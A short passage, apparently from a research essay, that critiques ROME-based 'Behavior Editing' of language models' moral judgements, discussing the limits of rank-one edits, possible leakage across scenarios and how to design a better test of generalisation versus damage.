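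ROME's update also limits what a model can learn from a single edit, because it moves all other stored values along one line. Such a shift could make a model more honest in general, or just make one verdict more likely. It cannot add a condition such as "break a promise only if the benefit is large", unless later layers already make that distinction.

It is also unclear why one ROME edit should affect so many moral scenarios when single factual edits barely affect neighbouring subjects. The scenarios' keys may overlap more than the keys of names do, or the model may score opposing verdicts so closely that a small change reverses the result. Measuring leakage at the keys of the test scenarios would help distinguish these explanations.

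On current evidence, the broad effects of Behavior Editing could be either damage or useful generalisation. A rise in accuracy on balanced scenarios would point to generalisation, because a model cannot score well on them by repeating one verdict. A fall in accuracy could come from a change in moral outlook, a bias towards one answer or a loss of understanding. A better test would follow Ji in deciding before the edit which judgements should change and which should stay the same. It would also check that the model still understands the facts of each case.
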